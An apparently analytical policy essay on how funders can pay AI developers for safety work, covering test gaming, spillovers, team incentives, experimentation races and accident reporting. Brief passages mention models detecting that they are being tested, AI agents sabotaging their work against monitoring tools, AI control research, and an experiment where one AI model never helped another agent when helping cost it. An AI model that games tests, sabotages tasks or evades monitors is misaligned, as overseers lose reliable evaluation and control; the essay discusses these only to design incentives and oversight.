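### Secret tests

Supporters of outcome payments can reply that schools have long dealt with gaming by keeping exam questions secret. If fresh questions cut the weight of gaming from 1 to 0.5, the share of the gain that a payment can capture rises from 50% to 80%. An independent examiner would have to hold the questions and replace them after use, and the developer would need a way to challenge a score without seeing the whole test.

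A funder can also keep the subject of the test secret. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an agent with two tasks. The agent knows which is easier for it, but the funder does not. If the funder announces the weight of each task, the agent puts too much effort into the easier one. The funder can instead choose at random, after the agent has done the work, which task will count for more. A cautious agent will then work on both.

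This works only because the agent dislikes risk. Suppose one task will earn $1 million per unit and the other $500,000, and each is equally likely to be the better paid. An agent that cares only about its average pay treats both as worth $750,000 per unit and still favours the easier one. Ederer and colleagues also prove that an open contract is better if the agent has no private knowledge about which task is easier, or if the funder has little need for a balance between the tasks. This kind of secrecy would work on a large developer only if the stakes were high enough to make the developer cautious.

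Neither policy stops a model from detecting that it is being tested. Examiners can base tests on realistic work, but developers and examiners will have to keep updating the tests as models improve.

### Waiting before paying

A funder could also hold back payment until a model has been in use for several years, when more of its faults are known. Workers' compensation premiums in British Columbia and Ontario offer a rough comparison. British Columbia adjusts premiums gradually, based on an employer's long-term record. At the time of the study, Ontario gave rebates and surcharges at the end of each year. The Institute for Work & Health followed 6,600 organisations in British Columbia and 13,000 in Ontario for five years. Claims fell faster and further under Ontario's system, but the effects lasted longer in British Columbia.

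Emile Tompa, who led the study, suggests that a slow system may reduce the temptation to manage claims aggressively for a short time. It may also discourage expensive improvements, because employers wait years for the reward. A developer that discounts future payments at 10% a year would value $10 million due in five years at $6.2 million today. By the time the money arrived, the model would probably be obsolete and the staff who did the work might have left.

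People can also game any deadline, as the Ontario claims that reopened after the employer's responsibility had ended suggest. They can game a fixed target in a similar way. Gibbons describes managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, and who shifted the timing of shipments to make sure earnings rose.

Payment in proportion to results removes the reason to aim for a particular number. Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that when a funder does not know everything an agent could do, a proportional contract gives the best guaranteed result, as Dütting and colleagues explain. But in his model the funder bases payment on what it actually values, so the guarantee does not protect against a developer that games a test.

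### Combining measures

Combining several imperfect measures can sometimes produce a good one. Suppose a test score counts real work and gaming equally, and inspectors can measure gaming by looking for test-like material in the training data. If a funder pays for the score and deducts for gaming at the same rate, the payment depends only on real work. Even if the deduction cancels only 80% of the gaming's weight, the payment can capture 96% of the possible gain.

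A funder that uses several measures needs ones with different faults. If a model can recognise every test in a set, running more of those tests will not reveal how it behaves with users. It also helps to keep some measures out of the payment formula. Lee and colleagues could judge the hospital infection policy because they had records that did not affect payments. A funder of AI safety could likewise pay on one set of tests and use another only to check whether the improvement was real.

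### Paying for solved problems

Paying for solutions to specific technical problems may be easier than paying for safety as a whole. A funder could, for example, offer $50 million for a monitoring tool that catches at least 95% of an independent team's attempts to make an AI agent sabotage its work, and that raises no more than one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary tasks. The funder could also pay the independent team for every attempt the tool missed. This would give the people best placed to find weaknesses in the measure a reason to look for them before the funder paid for the tool.

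Paying only for work that can be measured well avoids much of the gaming, but it leaves most safety work unpaid. If there are four equally valuable kinds of work and the funder pays only for one that it can measure perfectly, it captures a quarter of the possible gain. If it instead uses a broad measure that covers all four, but a developer can raise its score on each as much by gaming as by real work, it captures half. The narrow payment is better only if gaming raises the broad score more than about 1.7 times as much as real work does. That might well be true of a published safety test that a developer can train on, but it is less likely for a new test run by an independent examiner.

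## What changes when safety methods spread between developers

A monitoring tool does more good if every developer uses it, but the developer that builds it pays the whole cost. When other developers can learn a lot from one developer's safety work, that is a reason to pay the developer more. These spillovers also affect which kinds of payment work, because a developer has some choice about whether to share what it learns.

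### How much to pay for spillovers

Suppose there are *N* developers, and the next unit of safety work is worth 1 to the developer that does it. Each of the others gains a share σ of that value from what the developer learns, so the work is worth 1 + σ(*N* − 1) to the industry as a whole. Left alone, the developer stops when another unit costs 1. If the funder refunds a share *s* of the cost, it stops when (1 − *s*) times the cost equals 1. To make it continue until the cost equals the value to the whole industry, the funder has to set

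*s* = 1 − 1/[1 + σ(*N* − 1)].

With four developers and σ = 0.5, the work is worth 2.5 to the industry and the right refund is 60%.

| Share each rival gains (σ) | 2 developers | 4 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 43% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 60% | 82% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 90% |

The 25% credit proposed in the US would be right for four developers only if each rival gained about a ninth as much as the developer that did the work. The formula also leaves out the public's gain. In the small model, with four developers and σ = 0.5, the developer would get 20% of the value, its rivals 30% in total, and the public 50%.

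The spread of safety methods between developers justifies a larger subsidy, but the funder still can't verify effort. In the small model, a 60% refund on spending raises spending from 0.22 to 0.56 but effort only from 0.22 to 0.26, and it closes 18% of the gap. If the funder could verify effort and refund 60% of its cost too, spending and effort would both rise to 0.67, closing 44% of the gap.

### How fast methods spread

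Nobody seems to have measured how fast safety methods spread between developers. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, but OpenAI did not use it in a major commercial model until about five years later. In December 2022, Anthropic published a variant that replaces some human ratings with an AI's. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that developers have refined these methods extensively and still rely on them.

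Research on controlling AI agents that might be untrustworthy is more recent. An influential paper appeared in December 2023, and by the summer of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were monitoring their own agents. That suggests a delay of less than three years between publication and use, although the companies might have built monitors without the paper.

These examples probably overstate how fast safety methods usually spread, because both methods also make products more useful, and methods that nobody copies get little attention. Copying a method also doesn't guarantee that it works. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence that these are effective in the long term.

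The right refund doesn't depend much on how quickly rivals adopt a method. Suppose a method is useful for three years. Rivals that adopt it after one year get two thirds of the benefit, and rivals that adopt it after two years get one third. With four developers, the right refund is 67% in the first case and 50% in the second.

Some safety work hardly spreads between developers. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) mentions the costs of slowing development, limiting where a model can be used and keeping emergency capacity ready. A rival can copy the design of a monitoring system, but not the care someone takes in reading its alerts. A funder should therefore pay the extra subsidy only for research that others can use.

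### Why developers withhold methods

A developer may keep a method secret because the method attracts customers. If sharing it in the four-developer example moved business worth 0.3 to rivals, the developer would keep only 0.7 of the work's 2.5 in value. The right refund would rise from 60% to 72%. Even with that refund, the developer would prefer to do the work and keep the results to itself. Developers also have better reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of a safeguard can help attackers get past it.

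A developer benefits if its rivals avoid accidents. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear companies realised that one careless operator could ruin the whole industry's reputation. Trout expects the AI industry to face the same problem. A shared reputation is a reason to give rivals a safety method for free, though it also tempts each developer to let the others pay for the research.

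Sharing capability research would have a different effect. In Gan's model of the AI race, developers that immediately published all their capability findings would slow down to the pace they would choose if they decided together, because nobody could get ahead and each would bear all the extra danger its research created. Real publications come late, leave out some of the work and reach foreign rivals. A funder that required developers to publish their safety research but not their capability research would leave the capabilities race largely unchanged.

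### Relative pay and joint pay

Suppose four developers each have 100 incidents a year, and preventing one is worth $1 million to society. One developer could create a method that prevents 20 of its own incidents. If it shares the method, each of its three rivals also prevents 10, so the method is worth $50 million instead of $20 million. The funder pays $1 million for each incident prevented, but it can define that result in several ways.

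| What the payment depends on | Developer's reward if it keeps the method secret | Reward if it shares the method |
|---|---|---|
| Its own incidents | $20 million | $20 million |
| Its own incidents compared with its rivals' average | $20 million | $10 million |
| Everyone's incidents, with the payment split four ways | $5 million | $12.5 million |
| Everyone's incidents, with the full payment to each developer | $20 million | $50 million |

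Paying developers based on how they compare with one another removes the effect of shared luck. If a new hacking tool causes 30 extra incidents at every developer, relative pay does not change, whereas a developer paid on its own incidents loses $30 million. But relative pay also penalizes sharing safety methods. In this example, sharing the method halves the developer's reward, costing it $10 million. Doubling the payment rate would increase that loss to $20 million.

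A funder can adjust payments for some of the luck that affects all developers without comparing them with each other. For example, it could base the adjustment on the number of attacks that security firms record across the economy. Under this rule, a developer would not lose money by helping its rivals.

Paying developers for their joint result rewards sharing, but each developer receives only a quarter of the value it contributes. If a method is worth $50 million and costs $15 million to create, a developer that expects to receive $12.5 million won't create it.

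### Holmström's result on teams

Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that this problem has no solution if the team members divide the whole joint result among themselves and nobody can observe their effort. Each of the four developers would make the best choice only if its payment rose by $1 million for each additional incident the team prevented. Total payments would then rise by $4 million per incident, but the team would have only $1 million more to divide.

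An outside funder can restore effort by breaking budget balance, the requirement that payments add up to exactly what the team produced. The funder could pay every developer the full $1 million for each incident that any of them prevented. It would pay out $200 million for the shared method but could recover $150 million by charging each developer a fixed fee of $37.5 million to join. Alternatively, the funder could pay the developers only if the total number of incidents fell to a target, so any developer that slacked would risk its own payment.

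This makes sharing worthwhile but increases the risk to each developer. The hacking tool that caused 30 extra incidents at every developer would now cost each one $120 million. The developers also gain more from cheating together. If one of them hid an incident, the four would collect $4 million between them. They could also agree to spend $3 million to prevent an incident that did only $1 million of harm. The scheme works best if developers share methods but do not coordinate their response to the payments, and that may be hard to arrange.

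How much a small share discourages effort also depends on what team members care about. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with AI agents that could either earn a small reward or pay to uncover a danger facing another agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share of the team's reward made helping slightly unprofitable, and always helped when its share made helping slightly profitable. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 98% of cases where doing so was against its own interest. This is weak evidence about companies, but it is consistent with the case for choosing grant recipients who care about the results.

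A funder may also be able to see who made a discovery, which Holmström's argument does not allow for. Wu (2024), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, models several researchers looking for a breakthrough that may be impossible. If the winner takes the whole reward, the researchers persist with hopeless projects for fear that someone else will win. If they share it equally, they rely on one another and give up too soon. The best contract pays the winner more than the losers, but leaves the losers about as well off as if they had done other work. It leads the researchers to put in the right amount of effort even if they cannot see how hard the others work.

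A prize for a safety method could follow this rule, with a large payment for the developer that solved the problem and a smaller one for the others that tried. But Wu assumes that effort is equally productive for everyone and that the funder can identify the winner. The winner would be difficult to identify if the final method combined ideas from several developers. The contract also accounts only for the researchers' own rewards, so the funder would still have to pay extra for the public benefit.

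### When paying one company makes another do less

Safety work also benefits companies that build products on a developer's model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak safety requirement for these companies can make their products less safe.

In the simplest version of the model, a developer makes an AI model safer, and then a downstream company makes the finished product even safer. Revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 and the product's safety reaches 0.5.

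Now suppose a regulator requires the downstream firm's product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The developer can stop doing safety work, because the firm will do enough to meet the requirement and stay in business. The developer cuts its contribution by 0.25, the firm raises its own by 0.24, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245, while the firm's falls from 0.19 to almost nothing.

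The drop in safety is tiny here, but Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, some weak requirement will reduce safety under any revenue split that gives both companies a share. Stricter requirements for both companies can work much better. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the finished product 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each company gains from the other's extra work, but without the rule neither could trust the other to do it.

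This backfiring does not occur in Tsoy's model. One likely reason is that the developer does its safety work before it negotiates its fee, and a less safe AI model earns it less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on how to split the revenue before the developer does its safety work, so the developer keeps its share even if it cuts back on that work.

A subsidy paid only on certification can backfire in the same way as a rule. In the example, the funder could offer the downstream firm 0.06 for reaching a safety level of 0.49, which is just enough for the firm to do all the work itself. The developer can then stop again, and the funder has paid for a slightly less safe product. A proportional subsidy avoids this because it sets no target that the firm will reach whatever the developer does. If the funder refunded half of the firm's costs, the firm would add 0.5, the developer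 would still add 0.25, and safety would rise to 0.75.

Even a proportional payment can displace work if one developer's safety work reduces another's need for it. Suppose each of four developers does just enough research to reach a certain level of knowledge, and half of what its rivals learn counts towards that level. If the funder gets one developer to do an extra unit of research, each of the other three cuts back by a quarter of a unit, so the total rises by only a quarter of a unit. If they could use everything their rivals learned, the total would not rise at all. A funder should therefore be careful about paying only the most cooperative developer.

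### Pooling the research

The simplest way to spread methods is to require developers to publish subsidised work, as the proposed US credit does. The funder may have to pay more, because publishing helps a developer's rivals. Developers should also have to publish enough detail for rivals to use the method, except for information that would help attackers.

Developers can also share the cost of research. Suppose a project costs $40 million and is worth $15 million to each of four developers. None would pay for it alone, but each would gain $5 million if they split the cost equally. Each would gain more if the other three paid, so the agreement should take effect only if all four join. When the developers decide together, they count the benefits to all of them, and the funder needs to add only the public's share. In the small model with four developers and σ = 0.5, the share of value they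 ignore falls from 80% to 50%.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists other things developers could pool, including tests, reports of close calls and computing power for safety work. Some of this already happens through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The Forum has a fund for independent safety research and an agreement to share information, but has published few details of how the agreement works.

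A mutual insurer could make joint funding more dependable. If governments required developers to buy insurance and the developers formed a mutual, they would all pay for its research through their premiums. An insurer with competitors has less reason to fund such research, because once it has made a customer safer, another insurer can offer that customer a lower price. Trout cites studies in which monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses.

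The American nuclear industry has a similar arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident, it set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, does research and shares best practices. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, covers only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. The institute relies mainly on peer pressure, but it can also turn to the regulator. It once forced out the chief executive of a plant owner by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

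A mutual would probably favour research that could soon reduce its members' claims. Trout thinks this could include ways of controlling untrustworthy AI agents and testing for dangerous capabilities, but not speculative new ways of building AI. If courts held developers liable only for falling below industry standards, a mutual might also avoid research that raised those standards. Strict liability would remove that problem, but somebody would still have to check that the mutual's researchers were doing good work.

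### Antitrust law

Cooperation between competitors can break antitrust law, and Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution could discourage it. The US government withdrew its general guidelines on such cooperation in December 2024. It asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by that summer, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

Sharing safety methods seems to carry fairly little antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former antitrust officials doubt developers need an exemption. It suggests following a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, in which US regulators said competitors could usually exchange technical information about threats. OpenAI's policy chief said in September 2026 that the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according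 to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Two senators have nonetheless proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats such as loss of control over AI.

Agreements to slow development are much riskier, because a court could treat them as agreements to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that the law on cooperative research gives only partial protection. A lawsuit filed in September 2026 accuses four developers of illegally agreeing to slow down (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026).

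A funder can reduce the legal risk by paying for a defined research project and keeping prices, customers and release dates out of the discussions. A mutual insurer would need more care, because if every developer had to buy insurance and the established companies controlled the only insurer, those companies could set conditions that kept new competitors out. Outside directors and a right of appeal would help prevent this.

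### Which schemes gain and lose

Large spillovers strengthen the case for subsidizing developers' spending more than the case for any other payment to them, but they also leave more of the problem unsolved. If a developer in the small model captured half the value of its work, the best subsidy would be 57%, which would add 0.43 to net value and close 48% of the gap. If the developer captures only a fifth, as before, the best subsidy adds 0.53 but closes only 33% of the gap, because the developer has less reason to put in hidden effort.

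Relative outcome payments lose the most effectiveness when methods spread, because a developer that shares a method with rivals reduces its own payment. Payments for a developer's own results lose less. If the funder measures everything except the 30% of the value that goes to rivals, an outcome payment could close 73% of the gap in the small model instead of all of it, which is still far more than the best subsidy could close. This assumes that the funder measures the rest accurately, and the developer would still have no reason to help rivals use its methods. To encourage sharing, the funder could make publication a condition of payment, or add a bonus when other developers adopt a method and an independent tester confirms that it works.

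Whether certification encourages developers to share safety methods depends on what the inspector checks. A standard that covers only a developer's own models gives the developer no reason to share, but the funder could also require it to publish its methods and adopt proven ones from elsewhere. Grants to outside researchers avoid much of this problem, because a university or nonprofit has no AI product to protect and usually wants others to use its work. These grants are a good way to pay for methods that spread easily, but someone inside each developer still has to use those methods carefully.

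## What changes when developers learn from each other's trials and accidents

Developers can learn from a rival's safety work without copying any of it. If one developer tries a new way of containing AI agents and it fails, the others know not to spend money on it. The developer that runs a trial gets only part of the benefit, so developers run too few trials and also have a reason to wait for their rivals' results.

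### A trial that nobody will pay for

Suppose a trial of a new safety method costs $25 million and succeeds one time in ten. If it succeeds, the method is worth $100 million to each of four developers. A developer that runs the trial gets a benefit of $10 million on average, so it won't spend $25 million. The four together would get a benefit of $40 million on average, so one of them should run it.

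A funder could offer a developer $15 million to run the trial, a 60% refund. But if the funder can't verify the quality of the work, the developer does better with a careless trial that costs $5 million and never finds anything. The developer would make a profit of $10 million on the careless trial but only break even on a careful one. Other developers might also drop a method that works because the careless trial found nothing.

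If the funder instead pays $150 million for a success, a careful trial earns the same $15 million on average and a careless one earns nothing. A slightly larger payment makes the careful trial worthwhile.

The drawback is that a developer paid only for successes has no reason to publish its failures, which are informative too. Suppose a success were worth $400 million to each developer, so that each would be willing to run the trial for itself. Publishing the result would then save the other three $25 million each, whether or not the trial succeeded, and nine times out of ten the result would be that the method doesn't work. The funder could require developers to register each trial before it starts, and refuse to pay for later successes if a developer has not published its failures.

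### Waiting for someone else to test

Even when every developer would gain from running the trial, each may hope that another will go first. If a success is worth $400 million, a developer gains $15 million on average by running the trial and $40 million if a rival runs it. At 10% interest, waiting a year costs the developer $1.5 million but saves it $25 million if a rival runs the trial in the meantime. The developer is therefore willing to wait if the chance of a rival doing so is at least 6%.

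If the four developers behave alike and cannot agree on who goes first, the chance that at least one of them runs the trial in a given year is about 8%. The average delay is almost 12 years, whereas a lone developer would start at once. With ten developers, the delay would be 14 years. Real developers would probably talk before then, but a funder could end the delay immediately by commissioning one of them to run the trial.

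Economists call this problem strategic experimentation. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) found two opposing effects. Developers test less because they can learn from others' trials without running their own. But a developer may also test more now if its results will encourage others to continue the work, because it can learn from their later trials.

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, study a simpler case in which the second effect disappears. Each of *N* players divides its time between a familiar method and a new one that either works for everyone or never works. The players see one another's results. They become more pessimistic as long as nobody succeeds, and the first success proves that the new method works. If the players cooperate, they should give up when the probability that it works falls to

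μ*s*/[(μ + *N*)(*g* − *s*) + μ*s*].

Here *s* is the yearly value of the familiar method, and *g* is the average yearly value of the new one if it works. The term μ is the interest rate divided by the average number of successes a working method produces each year.

For example, suppose the familiar method is worth 1 a year and the new one 3 if it works. A developer working full-time on a method that works would succeed once every five years on average, and the interest rate is 10%, so μ is 0.5. The developers initially think the new method is as likely to work as not.

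| | Probability at which they give up | Years of work before giving up, added across developers | Chance of abandoning a method that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer alone | 14% | 9 | 17% |
| Four developers, each acting for itself | 14% | 9 | 17% |
| Four developers cooperating | 5% | 14 | 6% |

Three extra developers do not increase the total amount of testing here. Keller and colleagues find the same total as long as the players switch only a limited number of times between testing and waiting, though testing goes faster if they share the burden more equally. If they could keep taking turns with smaller and smaller trials, they could do nearly the right amount of testing, but still too slowly.

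Bolton and Harris's encouraging effect is missing because a success settles the question, so the developer that had it has nothing useful to learn from later trials. In safety research, a success may often be less conclusive. A method that stops today's AI agents from sabotaging their work might not stop the next generation, so a developer with a promising result could still gain from its rivals' tests. Funders probably do the most good by paying for trials that give a decisive answer, since developers have the least reason to start those themselves.

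### When nobody can see who is working

Developers may also be unable to see how hard their partners are working. *Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) models a team working on a project that may be impossible. Free-riding makes the members do less work and put it off. Their effort declines as time passes without success but never stops, and a larger team takes longer to succeed.

Suppose two developers work on a problem that is equally likely to be solvable or not. If it is solvable, each has a 20% chance of solving it in a year. After both have worked for a year without success, the chance that it is solvable falls to 39%. If one of them secretly did nothing, the chance is actually 44%. But its partner thinks both worked, so it estimates 39% and may give up too soon.

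This also helps explain why better monitoring may not help. If the partner could see that the other developer had done nothing, it would know that the chance was still 44% and would be willing to do more of the work the following year, so the idle developer would benefit from being caught. A funder can avoid this by cutting payments to a developer it catches idling, but developers that pool their research without a funder may have no such penalty.

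Bonatti and Hörner find that deadlines can help, because a developer cannot put off the work past the deadline. A funder could, for instance, pay for a joint project for two years and refuse to extend it. Some good projects will then end just before they would have succeeded, and the funder has to resist extending them.

Developers may be able to see what their rivals are working on but not what they have found. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, show that this secrecy increases testing. A developer that sees a rival continue with a method infers that the rival may have had a success, and becomes more willing to test the method too. Each developer also has a reason to continue after a failure, to encourage the other. In equilibria where the developers don't randomise, they do at least the socially best number of trials and at most twice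 that number.

Renault and colleagues' model has only two players, and neither loses anything when the other succeeds, so it describes competing AI companies imperfectly. But it suggests a drawback to requiring developers to publish every result. Publication prevents duplicated trials, but it also makes it easier for developers to wait for someone else to run them. A funder that requires publication should expect to pay for more of the trials itself.

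### Milestone payments

Funders often pay for long projects one milestone at a time. If a milestone is an interim finding that only the research team can see, the team may hide it.

Suppose a year's work costs a team $1 million. Before the team has any findings, its chance of success in a year is 20%, so the funder has to offer a success bonus of at least $5 million. After a promising finding, the chance rises to 50% and a $2 million bonus is enough. If the funder cuts the bonus to that amount when the team reports the finding, the team will only break even from then on. If the team doesn't report it, the bonus stays at $5 million and the team gains $1.5 million a year on average.

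Li (2026) works out the best contract for this problem in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*. The funder announces in advance a bonus for success that depends only on when the success comes. The bonus starts high and rises during a research stage, then drops to a low, constant level. Only a team that has privately found something promising will keep working for the low bonus, so the funder doesn't have to ask which teams those are. The US National Institutes of Health similarly sets each year's funding in advance and uses progress reports to decide whether a project should continue.

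Li proves that the funder gains nothing by checking the findings a team reports, because the team can still hide a finding even if it can't fake one. The funder can do better only if it sees findings whether or not the team reports them. This is another advantage of having inspectors inside a laboratory over auditing what the laboratory submits.

Li's main result assumes that everyone can see the final success. If only the developer knows that its safety method works, a rising bonus gives it a reason to delay the announcement while its rivals go without the method. Li finds that under certain conditions the best bonus schedule in this case never rises.

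A team that has not yet succeeded may also not know whether its approach is wrong or the problem is very hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) finds that a team that receives only part of the value of success tries too few approaches and spends too long on each. Promising the team a larger share for early success encourages it to try more approaches from the start. But as failures accumulate and the problem looks harder, the team may need a larger share to continue. The best contract can therefore tolerate or even reward early failure, as Manso also found.

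For a safety project, a funder could combine these results by announcing the payments for success at the start and using interim reports only to decide whether to continue. If the developer could hide a success, the funder should avoid payments that rise quickly.

### Paying developers to find out

A developer may need to learn something before it decides how much safety work to do. For example, before it buys a system to monitor its AI agents, it might study whether they are likely to sabotage their work. A flat subsidy for the monitoring system can make the developer less willing to do the study.

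Suppose the system costs $10 million. If the agents are dangerous, it is worth $14 million to the developer and $12 million to others. If they are not, it is worth $2 million to the developer and nothing to others. The two cases are equally likely. The table gives average gains in millions of dollars, before the cost of the study.

| | No subsidy | $6 million in either case | $12 million if the agents are dangerous | Society's gain |
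|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding without a study | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Deciding after a study | 2 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Value of the study | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The flat subsidy of $6 million equals the average benefit to others, and it leads to the right decision about the monitoring system with or without a study. But it lowers the study's value to the developer from $2 million to $1 million, while the study is worth $4 million to society. If the study costs $1.5 million, a developer with no subsidy will do it, but one with the flat subsidy will skip it and buy the system.

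The flat subsidy fails because it pays the developer the same amount whether the system it buys turns out to be useless to others or something they need. Paying $12 million only if the agents prove dangerous gives the developer the same incentive as society to find out whether they are. A developer that buys the system without a study receives $6 million on average under both schemes.

In *Investment Subsidies with Spillovers and Endogenous Private Information* (2025), Luca Colombo, Gianluca Femminis and Alessandro Pavan prove a general version of this result for companies deciding whether to invest in a new technology. They assume that the government can verify neither how much each company learns nor how it uses what it knows. A flat subsidy can be enough if the companies already have their information, but if they have to gather it, the subsidy must vary with how conditions turn out.

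If the government doesn't know what the information costs, the subsidy must also depend on how many companies invested. Each investment is worth more to other companies when more of them have invested, and how many invest depends on how much the companies chose to learn. The government therefore can't calculate the right subsidy for each set of conditions in advance, but it can announce a rule and apply it after the companies have invested. In the monitoring example, the $12 million might be $4 million for each of three rivals that also bought a system. If only two did, the payment should be $8 million.

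The government doesn't need to know the conditions until the companies have invested, but even then, they could be hard to determine for AI safety. There may be no way to tell afterward how dangerous a set of agents was, especially if the monitoring worked. Colombo and colleagues also assume many small companies and deliberately leave out learning from rivals, so their formula would need to change to apply to a handful of large developers.

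Subsidies can also make it harder for rivals to learn from a developer's choices. Lukyanov and Zolotarev (2026), in *Hidden Eligibility and the Credibility of Adoption*, model an early user who has private evidence about a technology and a later user who sees only whether the first one adopted it. Suppose the technology has a 50% chance of working, the evidence is right 80% of the time, and adoption is worthwhile if the technology is at least 60% likely to work. Without a subsidy, the early user adopts only if the evidence is good, so the later user can infer that the technology is 80% likely to work and will adopt it too.

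Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the early user gets a subsidy large enough to make it adopt the technology whatever the evidence, and the later user doesn't know whether it got one. Adoption then implies only a 60% chance that the technology works. If the subsidy were any more likely, the later user would stop copying the early user. The government can restore some of the lost information by identifying some of the users who were eligible for the subsidy. For AI safety, it would usually be better to publish how well the subsidised method performed, which the later user in Lukyanov and Zolotarev's model cannot see.

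### Releasing too early and waiting too long

Releasing an AI model is also a kind of trial, because the developer and its rivals find out whether the model is safe. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (*AI Safety and Competition*, 2026) model two companies that can each release a model now or test it privately first. The test sometimes misses a fault, while a release always reveals one. A company that releases a safe model first keeps more than half the market when its rival follows. Because the two models use similar technology, one company's result is also evidence about the other's model.

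Learning from each other's trials and accidents can lead developers to release too soon or wait too long. Suppose two companies each have a model, and the models are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 55% chance that they are unsafe. A safe model earns $100 million in each of two periods, and an unsafe one costs $100 million before its developer withdraws it. If both companies release, they split the profit or the cost. The table gives each company's average profit in millions of dollars.

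| | Test finds every fault; first company keeps 80% of the market | Test finds 85% of faults; first company keeps 52% |
|---|---|---|
| Both release now | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| It releases now and its rival waits | 26.0 | 13.4 |
| It waits and its rival releases now | 9.0 | 21.6 |
| Both test first | 22.5 | 14.9 |

When the first company to release keeps 80% of the market, each company earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release now, although both would earn more if they both tested first. When the first company keeps only 52%, each does better by waiting to learn from its rival, so neither releases, even though both would earn more if they both did.

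Choi and colleagues find that two companies are more likely to race to release their models when going first brings a larger advantage and when the models are more similar. Similarity matters because if one model is safe, the other probably is too, so the companies will have to share the market later. For a given first-mover advantage, as the models become more likely to be unsafe, the problem changes from releasing too early to waiting too long. If the risk is high enough, neither company releases at first, which also maximizes their joint profits.

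These comparisons concern the companies' profits, but a release that informs a rival may harm the public. Choi and colleagues find that if an unsafe model does enough harm, society usually does best when both companies wait. A funder should therefore be wary of paying developers to release sooner just so that others can learn.

Paying for better private tests is safer. In the right-hand column, a test that found every fault would make waiting the best choice for both companies together, so neither would need the other to experiment on the public. Better tests would not stop the race in the left-hand column, where the test is already perfect. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct regulation may be necessary in such cases, because governments have few ways to reduce the advantage of going first. Race models in which developers don't learn from each other's trials and accidents leave out the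 temptation to wait.

Choi and colleagues' formula can also set a developer's liability below the full harm its model causes. Suppose a safe model is worth three times as much to its users as it earns for its developer. The developer then receives a quarter of the total benefit, so the formula would make it pay only a quarter of the harm from an unsafe model. Full liability would make the developer too cautious unless somebody also paid it for the benefits to users. This result applies to a single developer, and competition could still lead to a race.

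### Protecting people who report accidents

Accidents and close calls produce some of the most useful information about safety, but the developer that has one may lose by reporting it. Suppose a report on a close call would save each of three rivals $10 million. Investigating the close call would cost the developer $2 million, and the bad publicity from reporting it would cost another $6 million. The rivals would save $30 million in total, but the developer will not report the close call unless somebody pays it at least $8 million.

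If the funder also charges a developer $20 million for each close call it hears about, it will have to pay the developer $28 million to report one, and $20 million of that will refund the charge. Without the payment, the developer has a strong reason to hide the close call, as some employers hid injury claims, and its rivals may repeat the mistake.

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

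The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by arranging for another agency to collect confidential reports. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have reported mistakes and close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that NASA runs the system for the FAA. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

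According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), the EU's 2014 reporting regulation requires some reports, invites others and makes authorities remove identifying details. It also relies on "just culture", the principle that people should not be punished for honest mistakes but remain responsible for gross negligence and deliberate violations.

There is good evidence that protection can increase reporting. After Denmark introduced confidential reporting without punishment for air traffic controllers in 2001, Naviair, the country's air traffic control service, received more than 900 reports in a year, up from about 15 the year before. The new law also made reporting compulsory, so protection may not explain the whole increase.

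It is much harder to tell how many accidents these systems have prevented. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision warnings have also improved. The number of voluntary reports isn't a reliable measure either, because it also depends on how willing people are to report.

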